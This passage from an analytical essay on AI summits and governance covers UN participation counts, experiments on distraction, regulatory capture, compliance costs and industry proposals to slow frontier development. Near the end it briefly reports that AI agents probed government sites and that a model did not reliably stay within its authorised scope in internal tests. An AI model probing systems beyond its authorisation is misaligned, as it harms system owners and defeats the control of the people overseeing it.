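Conflict between states is a less noticed omission. Britain wanted to combat misuse "by non-state actors", and CSIS observed that the talks on cybersecurity stayed within that limit, although the debate in Washington was largely about China. Discussing how states use AI against one another would have set the United States against China at a summit whose host had worked hard to get both to attend. Terrorist use of chatbots was a safe issue in Bachrach and Baratz's sense. But governments do discuss military AI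 at separate conferences, and calling the omission a nondecision would require evidence that somebody asked to discuss the subject at Bletchley and was refused. If it was a nondecision, it suited military powers in general, including China, more than the North in particular.

### What the UN's count can prove

Critics who say that the South had no part in setting the agenda often rely on a count in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body, a panel of experts chosen by the UN secretary-general, checked which countries had endorsed each of seven international initiatives. These were the OECD and G20 AI principles (both 2019), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024), a G7 ministers' statement (2023), the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial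 statement.

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven. Another 118 UN members belonged to none, and the remaining 68 had joined between one and six. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of 23 in eastern Europe, and none of the 29 in the UN group that combines western Europe with countries such as the United States and Australia.

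The figures are right for this sample, but they depend a good deal on which texts the panel chose. The seven countries that were party to all seven texts are the members of the G7, and no other country could have qualified because one of the texts was a G7 statement. The panel also left out UN texts. If it had counted the resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the General Assembly adopted unanimously in March 2024, hardly any country would have been party to none. These choices make sense in a study of initiatives outside the UN, but people who repeat the result tend to forget them. For example, the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) described the sample as "all the current significant global AI governance initiatives".

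Only two of the seven texts came from the AI summits, and those two probably reduced the number of countries left out, because Bletchley and Seoul admitted African states that the older groups had not. The count also doesn't show whether a country received no invitation or never asked to join, and some of the initiatives accept new adherents. According to draft slides on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, nine of the 118 were among the top 60 AI nations. The other 109 therefore had comparatively little AI of their own, and a defender could give that as the reason for their absence. The advisory body accepted that selecting participants is understandable while governance is young, but replied that a technology that affects everyone eventually needs rules that everyone has helped to write.

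Counting members, however accurately, does not show who set the agenda. Kenya and Britain both count as parties to the Bletchley Declaration, although Britain chose the subject. The advisory body's list of topics that matter to particular regions but rarely appear in the major initiatives is more useful here. It includes access to computing power, the governance of training data, help with building capacity, discrimination against marginalised groups, and AI in armed conflict.

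The panel based this partly on a May 2024 poll of 348 experts from 68 countries. The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious within 18 months. Experts from outside the western group worried most about states using AI in armed conflict (4.20, against 4.03 among western experts). Malicious use by non-state actors, which was half of Bletchley's subject, ranked fourth in both groups, at 4.05 and 4.00. AI systems acting autonomously in ways nobody intended ranked last among western experts (2.95) and second to last among the others (3.28).

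Concern about misuse was high everywhere, and non-western experts were more worried about loss of control than western experts were. This does not fit the view that the North fears rogue machines while the South fears injustice. But neither group ranked loss of control near the top, so its place on the Bletchley agenda reflects the priorities of a particular community of researchers and officials more than expert opinion in the North. However, the 18-month horizon counts against any risk that depends on future systems, and the UN recruited the experts largely through its own networks.

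### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The open letter's complaint assumes that attention to distant risks comes at the expense of present ones. *Nature*'s editors took the same view in 2023, calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and urging serious discussion of actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes their editorial.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms by increasing hype and investment and making technology executives more prominent. Each step is open to doubt. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment doesn't by itself stop anyone from dealing with biased software. The paper concedes most about the executives, who could well distract from present harms when they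 resist regulation and recommend that companies regulate themselves.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, about immediate risks or about AI's benefits. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later studies, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

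The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. The figures in brackets are p-values, the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
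|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | not reported | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made participants somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Most of the estimates for immediate harms also rose, although only February's was statistically significant. In May, participants who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by almost half a point out of ten, but this result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. It is the only result that suggests distraction, and the larger June study did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi's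 statement that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is therefore more precise than their title. Participants in every group of the June study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

A citizen can worry about both extinction and biased loan decisions, and the questionnaire let participants rate both highly, but ministers at a summit have to choose. A summit has two days and about 100 places, and an official who spends the morning on biological weapons cannot spend it on predictive policing. Governments also fund institutes and hire staff, so an early choice of subject still has effects after news coverage has moved on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention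 are affected. All the participants were American or British, so the results don't measure opinion in the South.

Once Britain had chosen frontier risk as the subject, the summit was bound to crowd out some other concerns, but it is less clear that this happened in government more widely. The EU was completing its AI Act while the delegates met at Bletchley. The act bans uses such as social scoring and puts duties on "high-risk" systems in fields such as welfare and transport. It entered into force in August 2024, when official interest in frontier risk was near its height. Ashby argues in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* that governments can and should deal with both, but still thinks the G7, the OECD and the British summit had disproportionate influence on the debate. That seems a sounder criticism of Bletchley than crowding out, because it holds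 even if the focus on frontier risk distracted nobody.

### From Seoul to Paris

The Seoul summit in May 2024 kept frontier risk on the agenda but added innovation and inclusivity to safety as official themes. The ministers' work on severe risks and the companies' commitments continued directly from Bletchley. *AI regulation talk*, a critical essay on the summits published by Bot Populi in 2026, argues that the safety debate had already narrowed to malicious use and risk thresholds. It says governments at Bletchley had agreed to presume models dangerous until proven safe. The Bletchley Declaration contains no such principle, so the debate narrowed less than the essay suggests.

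The main break came in Paris in February 2025, at a meeting France called an "Action Summit". In the final statement, the signatories only noted the existing voluntary commitments on safety and gave much more space to openness, inequality between countries and help for developing ones. US Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech. Bot Populi reports that some commentators counted the new emphasis as a victory for development.

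The simplest explanation for why the summits moved away from frontier risk within fifteen months is that the host has the most influence over the agenda. Britain wanted a summit on frontier risk and got one, but it gave up much of its control when it let other countries take over the series. France, with India as co-organiser, wanted something else. If northern states, frontier firms and safety experts had controlled the agenda, it is hard to see why they would have let their subject go so soon. Hosts do set the agenda, but that power passes from one government to the next, which is not what Gramsci meant by leadership.

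Critics reply that the firms never needed frontier risk as such, and that commercial promotion soon served them better. Bot Populi argues that by 2024 the large technology companies had turned to making money from AI, and that governments followed. It links the Paris summit to about $100 billion of private investment in French AI, and blames corporate lobbying for the later weakening of the EU's AI Act. Nadesalingam, in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, points out that all three summits after Bletchley dropped "safety" from their titles, and compares them to trade fairs at which companies lobby governments to buy. But he wants the summits to return to Bletchley's principles, and objects that companies have pushed academics aside.

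This answer preserves the claim that firms have influence, but if business displaced the safety experts, the experts were not partners in a lasting bloc. In 2023 the critics said that talk of catastrophe served the companies, and by 2026 they were saying that its disappearance did. Both could be true of different companies at different times. But if the theory's supporters see corporate control in either agenda, they can't use either one as evidence unless they say which agenda the companies would have resisted.

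Binding international rules on the companies are a plausible candidate for a nondecision. Governments at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris adopted none, and the New Delhi declaration was also voluntary. This absence is better evidence of a nondecision than the rise and fall of frontier risk, because it lasted through every change of host and subject and clearly suits the firms. But corporate pressure is only one possible cause. Summits without a treaty mandate rarely produce law, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much wish to be bound.

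The change of host also bears on whether northern power shaped what southern governments want. When France and India offered a text about inclusion and development, southern governments signed it readily, and few seem to have missed frontier risk, which had evidently not become their own priority after Bletchley. A follower of Lukes could still argue that the North instilled the wish to catch up in AI at all. Bot Populi considers catching up impossible for most of the world, noting that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity and that in some countries a single AI chip costs 60 to 75 per cent of average annual output per person. These high prices don't show that the wish comes from northern power, because a government can want an expensive technology simply because it is useful. A critic would have to show what these governments would otherwise have wanted.

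## Incumbent advantage: whether safety rules protect the leading firms

AI companies gain from the lack of binding international rules, but the largest might also gain from such rules if they could comply more easily than their rivals. This would be an incumbent advantage even if the firms had not sought it. The hegemony thesis depends on this advantage to support its claim that frontier-risk governance favours members of the bloc.

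### Benefit, motive and order

People who say that safety rules protect the leading firms may be making any of three claims:

1. A rule benefits incumbents.
2. The incumbents sought it for that reason.
3. The benefit sustains a hegemonic order.

To support the first claim, a critic has to compare the firms' costs and market shares under the rule with what they would probably have been without it. This comparison doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Compulsory crash tests, for example, favour large carmakers because they can spread the cost over more cars, and this would be true even if every carmaker had opposed the tests.

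The second claim is about motive, so the best evidence would be internal documents. Without those, a researcher can look at how a company chooses between drafts of a law. If two drafts would protect the public equally well, a company that wants to keep rivals out will back the one that costs those rivals more. Support for a safety law does not prove that motive, because the company might be afraid of an accident.

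The third claim needs evidence from outside the market that the firms' gains help keep firms, governments and experts allied, and that other countries regard the rules as legitimate. A company can dominate an industry behind a legal barrier for decades without either being true.

Regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's, is a narrower idea than hegemony. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. As the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, summarises it, small, well-organised groups lobby the legislators who oversee their industry. Bruce Yandle added the example of Baptists and bootleggers, who both supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. According to R Street's review, such alliances need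 not be cynical. In AI, the Baptist might be a researcher who fears catastrophe and the bootlegger a company with a large legal department. The company's profit wouldn't make the researcher insincere or show that the company wrote the law.

AI is a likely area for regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to rapid innovation, concentrated resources, and how much more companies know than regulators do. Legislators who recognise their ignorance ask for expert help, and much of the expertise belongs to the dominant companies.

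### A $10 million compliance bill

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early warning system for frontier AI, describes "compliance moats", where only large laboratories can afford to obey the rules. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year in auditors, lawyers and testing staff. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue for three hypothetical firms, first under a law that covers everyone and then under one that exempts firms with revenue below $500 million.

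| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $47 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the law might close the smallest firm while barely affecting the largest. The exemption protects the smallest firm but leaves the middle firm worst off, because it pays 100 times the share of revenue that the leader pays and competes with small firms that pay nothing. A firm just below the exemption threshold has a reason to stay below it.

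In practice, compliance costs are only partly fixed. A company that releases more models files more reports and gives its auditors more to examine. Revenue may also be the wrong comparison for a company spending heavily on research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that compliance will be a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model, because only a few companies can attempt one, and only once or twice a year. If a training run costs $1 billion, $10 million in compliance costs adds 1 per cent.

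For the same reason, the exemption does little for a southern firm that wants to reach the frontier, though it protects small firms that stay small or build less ambitious models. A company in Lagos or Bengaluru with revenue of $50 million would save $10 million a year, but its main obstacle is the price of chips and electricity, which it faced before there was any safety law. If it grew enough to pay for frontier training out of its own income, its revenue would pass $500 million, and it would lose the exemption just as it began to compete with firms many times its size. Investors could pay for the training instead, but a rich parent company might disqualify the firm. In Illinois, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the revenue test includes affiliates, so a laboratory owned by a large Indian conglomerate might not qualify even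 in its first year.

### Compute thresholds

Legislators also use thresholds to limit who must comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, describes them as a standard way to spare some firms a burden and direct regulators' attention to the rest. SB 1047 set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. Later laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, 10^25, so its rules cover more models.

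A fixed compute threshold affects different firms over time. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold like this will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A rule that at first burdens only the leading firms could therefore become a barrier to smaller competitors without anyone lobbying for the change. A revenue test delays this, at least for the heaviest duties.

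Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that computing power is a poor measure of danger, since the Ukrainian army already uses very small models on modest hardware. They say that rules based on computing power give a few infrastructure owners influence over which evidence regulators see and which risks they take seriously. Large firms can absorb the cost of reporting, secure buildings and evaluators' visits, while small laboratories and public-interest researchers often can't. Gupta and Reddie add that compute thresholds become a barrier to entry in the Global South and force countries there to depend on northern services.

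This last argument applies much better to export controls than to safety reporting. A reporting threshold exempts every developer below it, including nearly all southern ones, whereas an export quota limits how many chips a country can buy. The US Commerce Department's "diffusion framework" of January 2025 gave allies easier access to advanced chips and capped the supply to many other countries, which would have been a real northern barrier to southern development. But within four months the department announced it would rescind the framework, partly because it burdened American industry. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, also gained from the removal of a barrier in December 2025, when the Trump administration allowed it to sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

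### Licences and open-weight models

A licence could be a much higher barrier than compliance costs, because a regulator can refuse to grant one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* outlines a scheme under which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky models, and access to the latest chips might depend on taking part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, proposed a licensing agency to a US Senate committee in May 2023, which contributed a lot to suspicion of the leading firms' motives. The three state laws do not require a licence.

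Licensing would also give the state power over the incumbents. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a powerful regulator could demand hidden access to models or punish laboratories that fell out of political favour. A firm that wanted protection from competitors would have to weigh that benefit against giving officials the power to close it.

Limits on open-weight models would favour some leading firms over others. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and modify them. Ball notes that these developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, and that users can remove the safeguards with little computing power. A company that runs its model on its own servers could therefore manage to comply with a law requiring monitoring, but compliance would be nearly impossible for one that gives its model away. Such a law would also harm southern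 developers who adapt open models because they can't afford to train their own. The safety concern is real, however, since criminals can modify a downloaded model just as easily. In 2025 Ball thought that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change.

Defenders of openness have interests too. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites research showing that companies often use "openness" to consolidate their power, despite talk of democratising AI. For example, a large company might give away a model so that developers come to depend on its other products.

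### The Seoul commitments: firms set their own limits

Firms can also gain an advantage by writing the standards that others use to judge them. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to set their own thresholds for when a severe risk becomes intolerable. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), asks each company to explain how it chose its thresholds and to give examples. If a company cannot keep the risk below its threshold, it promises not to develop or deploy the model. It must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in the process.

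The text gives governments a small role, mainly for "home governments", those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. They may advise on the thresholds and receive details that a company considers too sensitive to publish. Kenya's government has no such role for an American model that millions of Kenyans might use, unless the company chooses to include it. The text clearly favours states that have frontier firms over those that don't, but this doesn't divide North from South. China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are home governments too, because the UK government's list of signatories includes Zhipu, Samsung, Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

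The commitments have done little to keep anyone out of the market, because nobody enforces them. Four more companies joined after Seoul. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had not published one when it was compiled: the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, France's Mistral, America's Inflection, and the Technology Innovation Institute. All six remained free to sell their models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a report that three of the four developers that had earlier agreed at Bletchley to give Britain access to models before release had not yet done so.

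The standards matter more when a legislature copies them into law, as California did with SB 53 in September 2025. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said in a press release that it codified companies' voluntary commitments "to establish a level playing field". *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (Anthropic, 2025) said the bill would formalise what the company and many other frontier developers already did. Compliance would add little cost for a company with a published safety policy, but a competitor without one would have to start from nothing.

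Anthropic gave a different reason for its support. It argued that without a law, companies would be increasingly tempted to weaken their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. Both accounts are consistent with the bill, and which is right depends on whether the leading firms' policies prevent harm, not on who signed or supported it. If the policies reduce the risk, making laggards adopt them is an ordinary purpose of regulation, but if they are mostly paperwork, the law gives the leaders an advantage and the public gets little in return.

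### What policy experts fear

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about regulatory capture in American AI policy. Two interviews were with congressional staff, one current and one former, five were with people in universities or research, and ten were with people in civil society, four of them in Europe. The team sought a range of political views but contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They counted industry influence as capture only when it led to a policy outcome against the public interest.

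Most of the interviewees expected capture to produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition, and two of them doubted it. One said that AI companies had not yet managed to sell their products successfully, so shutting out competitors through regulation was not a current goal. That reason is weaker now, since state laws place the heaviest duties on firms defined partly by revenue above $500 million. The other said that barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. This argument still holds, and it implies that the leading firms don't need regulation to keep small rivals away.

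The former congressional staff member came closest to describing what later happened in California. This interviewee suggested that large companies may want their existing practices made law, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to meet the same standard. Others thought that some companies sincerely cared about public safety, or backed rules for political advantage when a competitor was behaving unpopularly.

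Interviewees named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews and direct advocacy in 13, but most did not think American AI policy was already captured. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, which makes it hard to agree on when an industry has defeated the public interest. The sample is small and the interviews took place before the main fight over SB 1047, so they are better evidence of what informed people feared than of what companies have done since.

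Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are more alarmed. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles published around the first three AI summits or collected by experts. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. The counts depend heavily on interpretation, since the two people who read each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their disagreements. Birhane and colleagues also say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. But their results are consistent with the interviews in showing that the industry usually argues for less regulation.

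### Which laws the firms supported

SB 1047 included mandatory tests and legal liability. According to ThePrint, Google and Meta expressed concerns about the bill in letters to Wiener, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. OpenAI also opposed the bill and said the federal government should regulate AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged a veto. After legislators had accepted many of the amendments Anthropic wanted and rejected many others, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this.

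SB 53, which followed the veto, replaced most of the technical requirements with disclosure. Large developers would have to publish safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill and praised its exemption for start-ups and smaller companies. AiNews' *Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53 breaking with tech opposition* (2025) listed the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and two industry groups among its opponents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

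Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It added yearly independent audits, which no other state had required. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* (2026), and the House passed it by 110 votes to none. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits because there were no national standards for them. Legislators amended the bill, partly at Anthropic's request, to clarify what auditors would examine and to protect companies' confidential information. They also delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. According to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent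 of the American AI market, enough to create a national standard in practice.

OpenAI thus opposed a law based on tests and liability, and two years later supported one based on disclosure and audits. An incumbent seeking an advantage would probably do the same. Liability grows with a company's customers and its capacity to do harm, so it falls hardest on the largest firms, while audit costs weigh more on smaller ones. The maximum penalty in Illinois, $3 million per violation, is also easier for the leaders to bear. It is about 0.006 per cent of annual revenue for a firm earning $47 billion, and 0.6 per cent for one earning $500 million.

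A company that only wanted to keep its own costs down would have made the same choices. The exemption for smaller firms is also hard to explain if the aim was to keep challengers out, since it spares most of them the main expense. The record shows that two leading firms helped obtain rules they could accept, which is better evidence that the rules benefited them than that they intended to exclude challengers.

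These laws do little to support the third claim. According to Mondaq, they apply to any developer whose models are accessible in the three states, so a company in Nairobi that trained a large enough model would have to comply to sell it there. The company would comply to gain access to a rich market, whether or not it thought the rules were sensible. Hegemony in Cox's sense requires the company and its government to accept the rules as legitimate.

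### National rules and political money

National governments have mostly moved towards looser rules. President Trump issued a deregulatory order on AI, and his administration later created a voluntary scheme for frontier models. Mondaq reports that the scheme lets the director of the National Security Agency set the compute threshold. Birhane and colleagues describe another of Trump's orders as a ban on state AI regulation, though Illinois passed its law anyway. They also say that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI grew weaker over successive drafts, until protections for human rights were optional. Britain delayed its AI bill.

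American policy has sometimes been harsh on a leading firm. In 2026, as Anthropic announced, the government issued an export control directive that suspended all access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's support for safety legislation, which had been more consistent than that of its main rivals, did not protect it.

OpenAI moved in the other direction on 9 September 2026, when it called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). A single federal law would be simpler to follow than several state laws, and it might also replace the stricter ones. OpenAI's position on a federal law that added liability would be a better test of its motives than its support for a law in general.

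The documented political spending mainly supports fewer rules. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. A congressional staff member told them that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Birhane and colleagues report that Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg formed a political fund and pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". That account may combine two separate funds, so the sum is approximate. If Brockman was paying for a campaign against regulation while OpenAI endorsed Illinois's law, the company's public position is a poor guide to its political influence.

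Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election, according to the same study. He had many other reasons to donate, so the donation is weak evidence of his views on AI safety.

### Firms that fight the rules

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz both opposed safety rules, although both could afford to comply. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition fits the theory that such rules protect the leading firms, because it invests in smaller companies and could expect some of them to suffer. Meta's opposition is harder to reconcile with the theory, because Meta is itself an incumbent. It suggests that Meta either saw no advantage in the rules or thought the disadvantages would be greater.

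Opponents of regulation also use the theory for their own purposes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a common argument that compliance costs divert money from innovation and could put start-ups out of business. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, especially those made by companies or investors, though the accusers may still be right about the economics.

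A neo-Gramscian could answer that capitalists rarely agree, and that the group leading a bloc has to win over the others. That is faithful to Gramsci, but it describes a contest for leadership that nobody has yet won. Another answer is that the summits serve the firms by producing voluntary promises in place of law. This fits the experts' fear of weak regulation and explains why Meta could sign the Seoul commitments but object to SB 1047. But supporters of the thesis cannot then say that strict safety rules are the firms' main protection. And in California, the voluntary promises supplied the contents of a law instead of preventing one.

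### The proposals to slow down

In September 2026 executives of some leading firms called for measures that no state law required. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies accept outside evaluators working inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

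Employees also raised the alarm. On 5 October, after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, New York's city council heard from current and recently departed laboratory staff, as KSAT reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council...* (2026). Employees have less to gain than owners from restricting competition, although many hold shares.

An agreement to limit the pace of AI development resembles a cartel, in which competitors produce less so that all of them earn more. Frontier firms spend heavily on each new model because they expect their rivals to do the same. If they all slowed down, they could spend less, keep selling their existing models and hold their current ranking. Competition law is a serious obstacle to such an agreement. Ball thinks that even sharing safety information directly could put companies at legal risk, and that a government or private body would have to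 act as an intermediary.

Some recent decisions look more like sacrifices. OpenAI said in September that it would pause most training and tool-using work on its most capable models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Cartel members restrain themselves because the others do too, but OpenAI acted alone. Its restraint was still partly self-interested, because another break-in by its agents could have cost it far more in lawsuits and lost customers.

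Anthropic's record shows how far a company will restrain itself when its rivals do not. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company in that position has a reason to want a collective slowdown, whether it is worried about safety or market share. Each firm would accept restraint if its rivals did, but would lose by being the only one. A cartel's customers pay more and get nothing for it, whereas a slowdown that gave researchers time to make AI agents controllable would benefit even people who never bought a model. The same agreement could raise prices and provide that wider benefit.

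Its terms would show which effect was stronger. If evaluators could publish their findings, it would be harder to use safety as a pretext. A limit that applied only to the most advanced models would let trailing firms in China, India or Brazil catch up, which would be against a cartel's interests. But if governments stopped anyone else from reaching the present frontier, perhaps by restricting chips, the limit would make the leaders' advantage permanent, and a southern firm would face a far greater obstacle than the cost of compliance. Amodei's three steps are compatible with either kind of limit.

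The proposal has also divided the alliance that the hegemony thesis describes. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons. Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Whatever they hoped to gain, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a slower pace against the wishes of the United States, the northern state whose support they would need most.

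## Co-optation: how to tell it from a real concession to southern states

If governments agreed to slow frontier AI, they would need the consent of many countries that build none of it. The leading states and firms could win that consent by giving up something they value, or by trasformismo, as Giolitti did when he drew workers' leaders into his governing coalition. In AI governance, trasformismo would mean that southern governments and critics gain seats, funds or favourable wording, while the same people still decide who builds the largest models, who gets the chips and when a model is ready for release.

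Critics of the summits rarely use Gramsci's term, so this account is a reconstruction. They come closest to it when writing about language. AI Now Institute's *Introducing the Series*, which opens a set of interviews on the New Delhi summit, complains that people there invoked important ideas in ways that "co-opt their force".

### An argument that cannot lose

Critics of the Bletchley summit objected that Britain had left out trade unions and given African countries little say. If Britain had invited them all, a critic could have called that co-optation. But if both excluding and including groups count as evidence of hegemony, no guest list could count against the hegemony thesis, so the actual guest list doesn't support it either.

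Co-optation is still a real thing. Historians can recognise it in Giolitti's Italy, as Cox could in the case of self-reliance, by comparing what the opposition had wanted with what it got. A critic of the AI summits therefore has to begin by naming the opponents and saying what they were asking for before they joined. Four questions follow, which are again a reconstruction:

1. Agenda: did the newcomers get officials to work on something they would otherwise have ignored?
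2. Resources: did the newcomers gain money, computing power or control that they would not have had anyway?
3. Binding rules: did they obtain a rule that makes a leading firm or state do something it had resisted?
4. Refusal: could they have said no without losing something they already had?

If the first three answers are no and the newcomers have dropped their demands, co-optation is the best description. A yes points to a concession. Hegemonic groups make concessions too, so the critic must then ask whether this one affected a vital interest. Plausible examples are the frontier firms' freedom to decide when to release a model and the United States' control over the supply of advanced chips. The last question is whether a government signed because it would suffer for refusing, which would be evidence of dominance more than of consent.

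Suppose African governments demanded the right to inspect any model sold in their countries. If they got two seats on an advisory panel and dropped the demand, that would be co-optation. A treaty that let them keep a model off the market would be a real concession, because the firms would lose something vital, and it would count against the thesis that frontier AI governance is a northern hegemonic project.

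### New Delhi: a southern host's agenda

Before it hosted the February 2026 summit, India had a clear demand for wider access to AI and the means of building it. NewKerala's *India Unveils New Delhi AI Commitments for Inclusive Global Tech Future* lists the summit's three themes as People, Planet and Progress, and one of the seven working areas was "democratizing AI resources". India did well on the agenda test because it put its own subject at the centre of the meeting, as Britain had done at Bletchley.

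It is less clear that anyone had to give way. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, welcomed the summits' move away from safety, though he suspected it was mostly cosmetic. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. Critics of frontier-risk governance had been making a similar argument for over two years. Because the strongest northern state uses that argument against the arrangements that are supposed to serve it, India's change of agenda looks more like a shared preference than a concession.

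India and its guests also seem to have settled the text in advance. A revised draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final version almost word for word, but still lists the endorsing countries as A, B and C. Private bargaining may have come before that draft, but the summit changed very little. The signatories avoided the question of who holds power over AI. Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026) points out that the word "power" appears in the declaration only within "empowerment".

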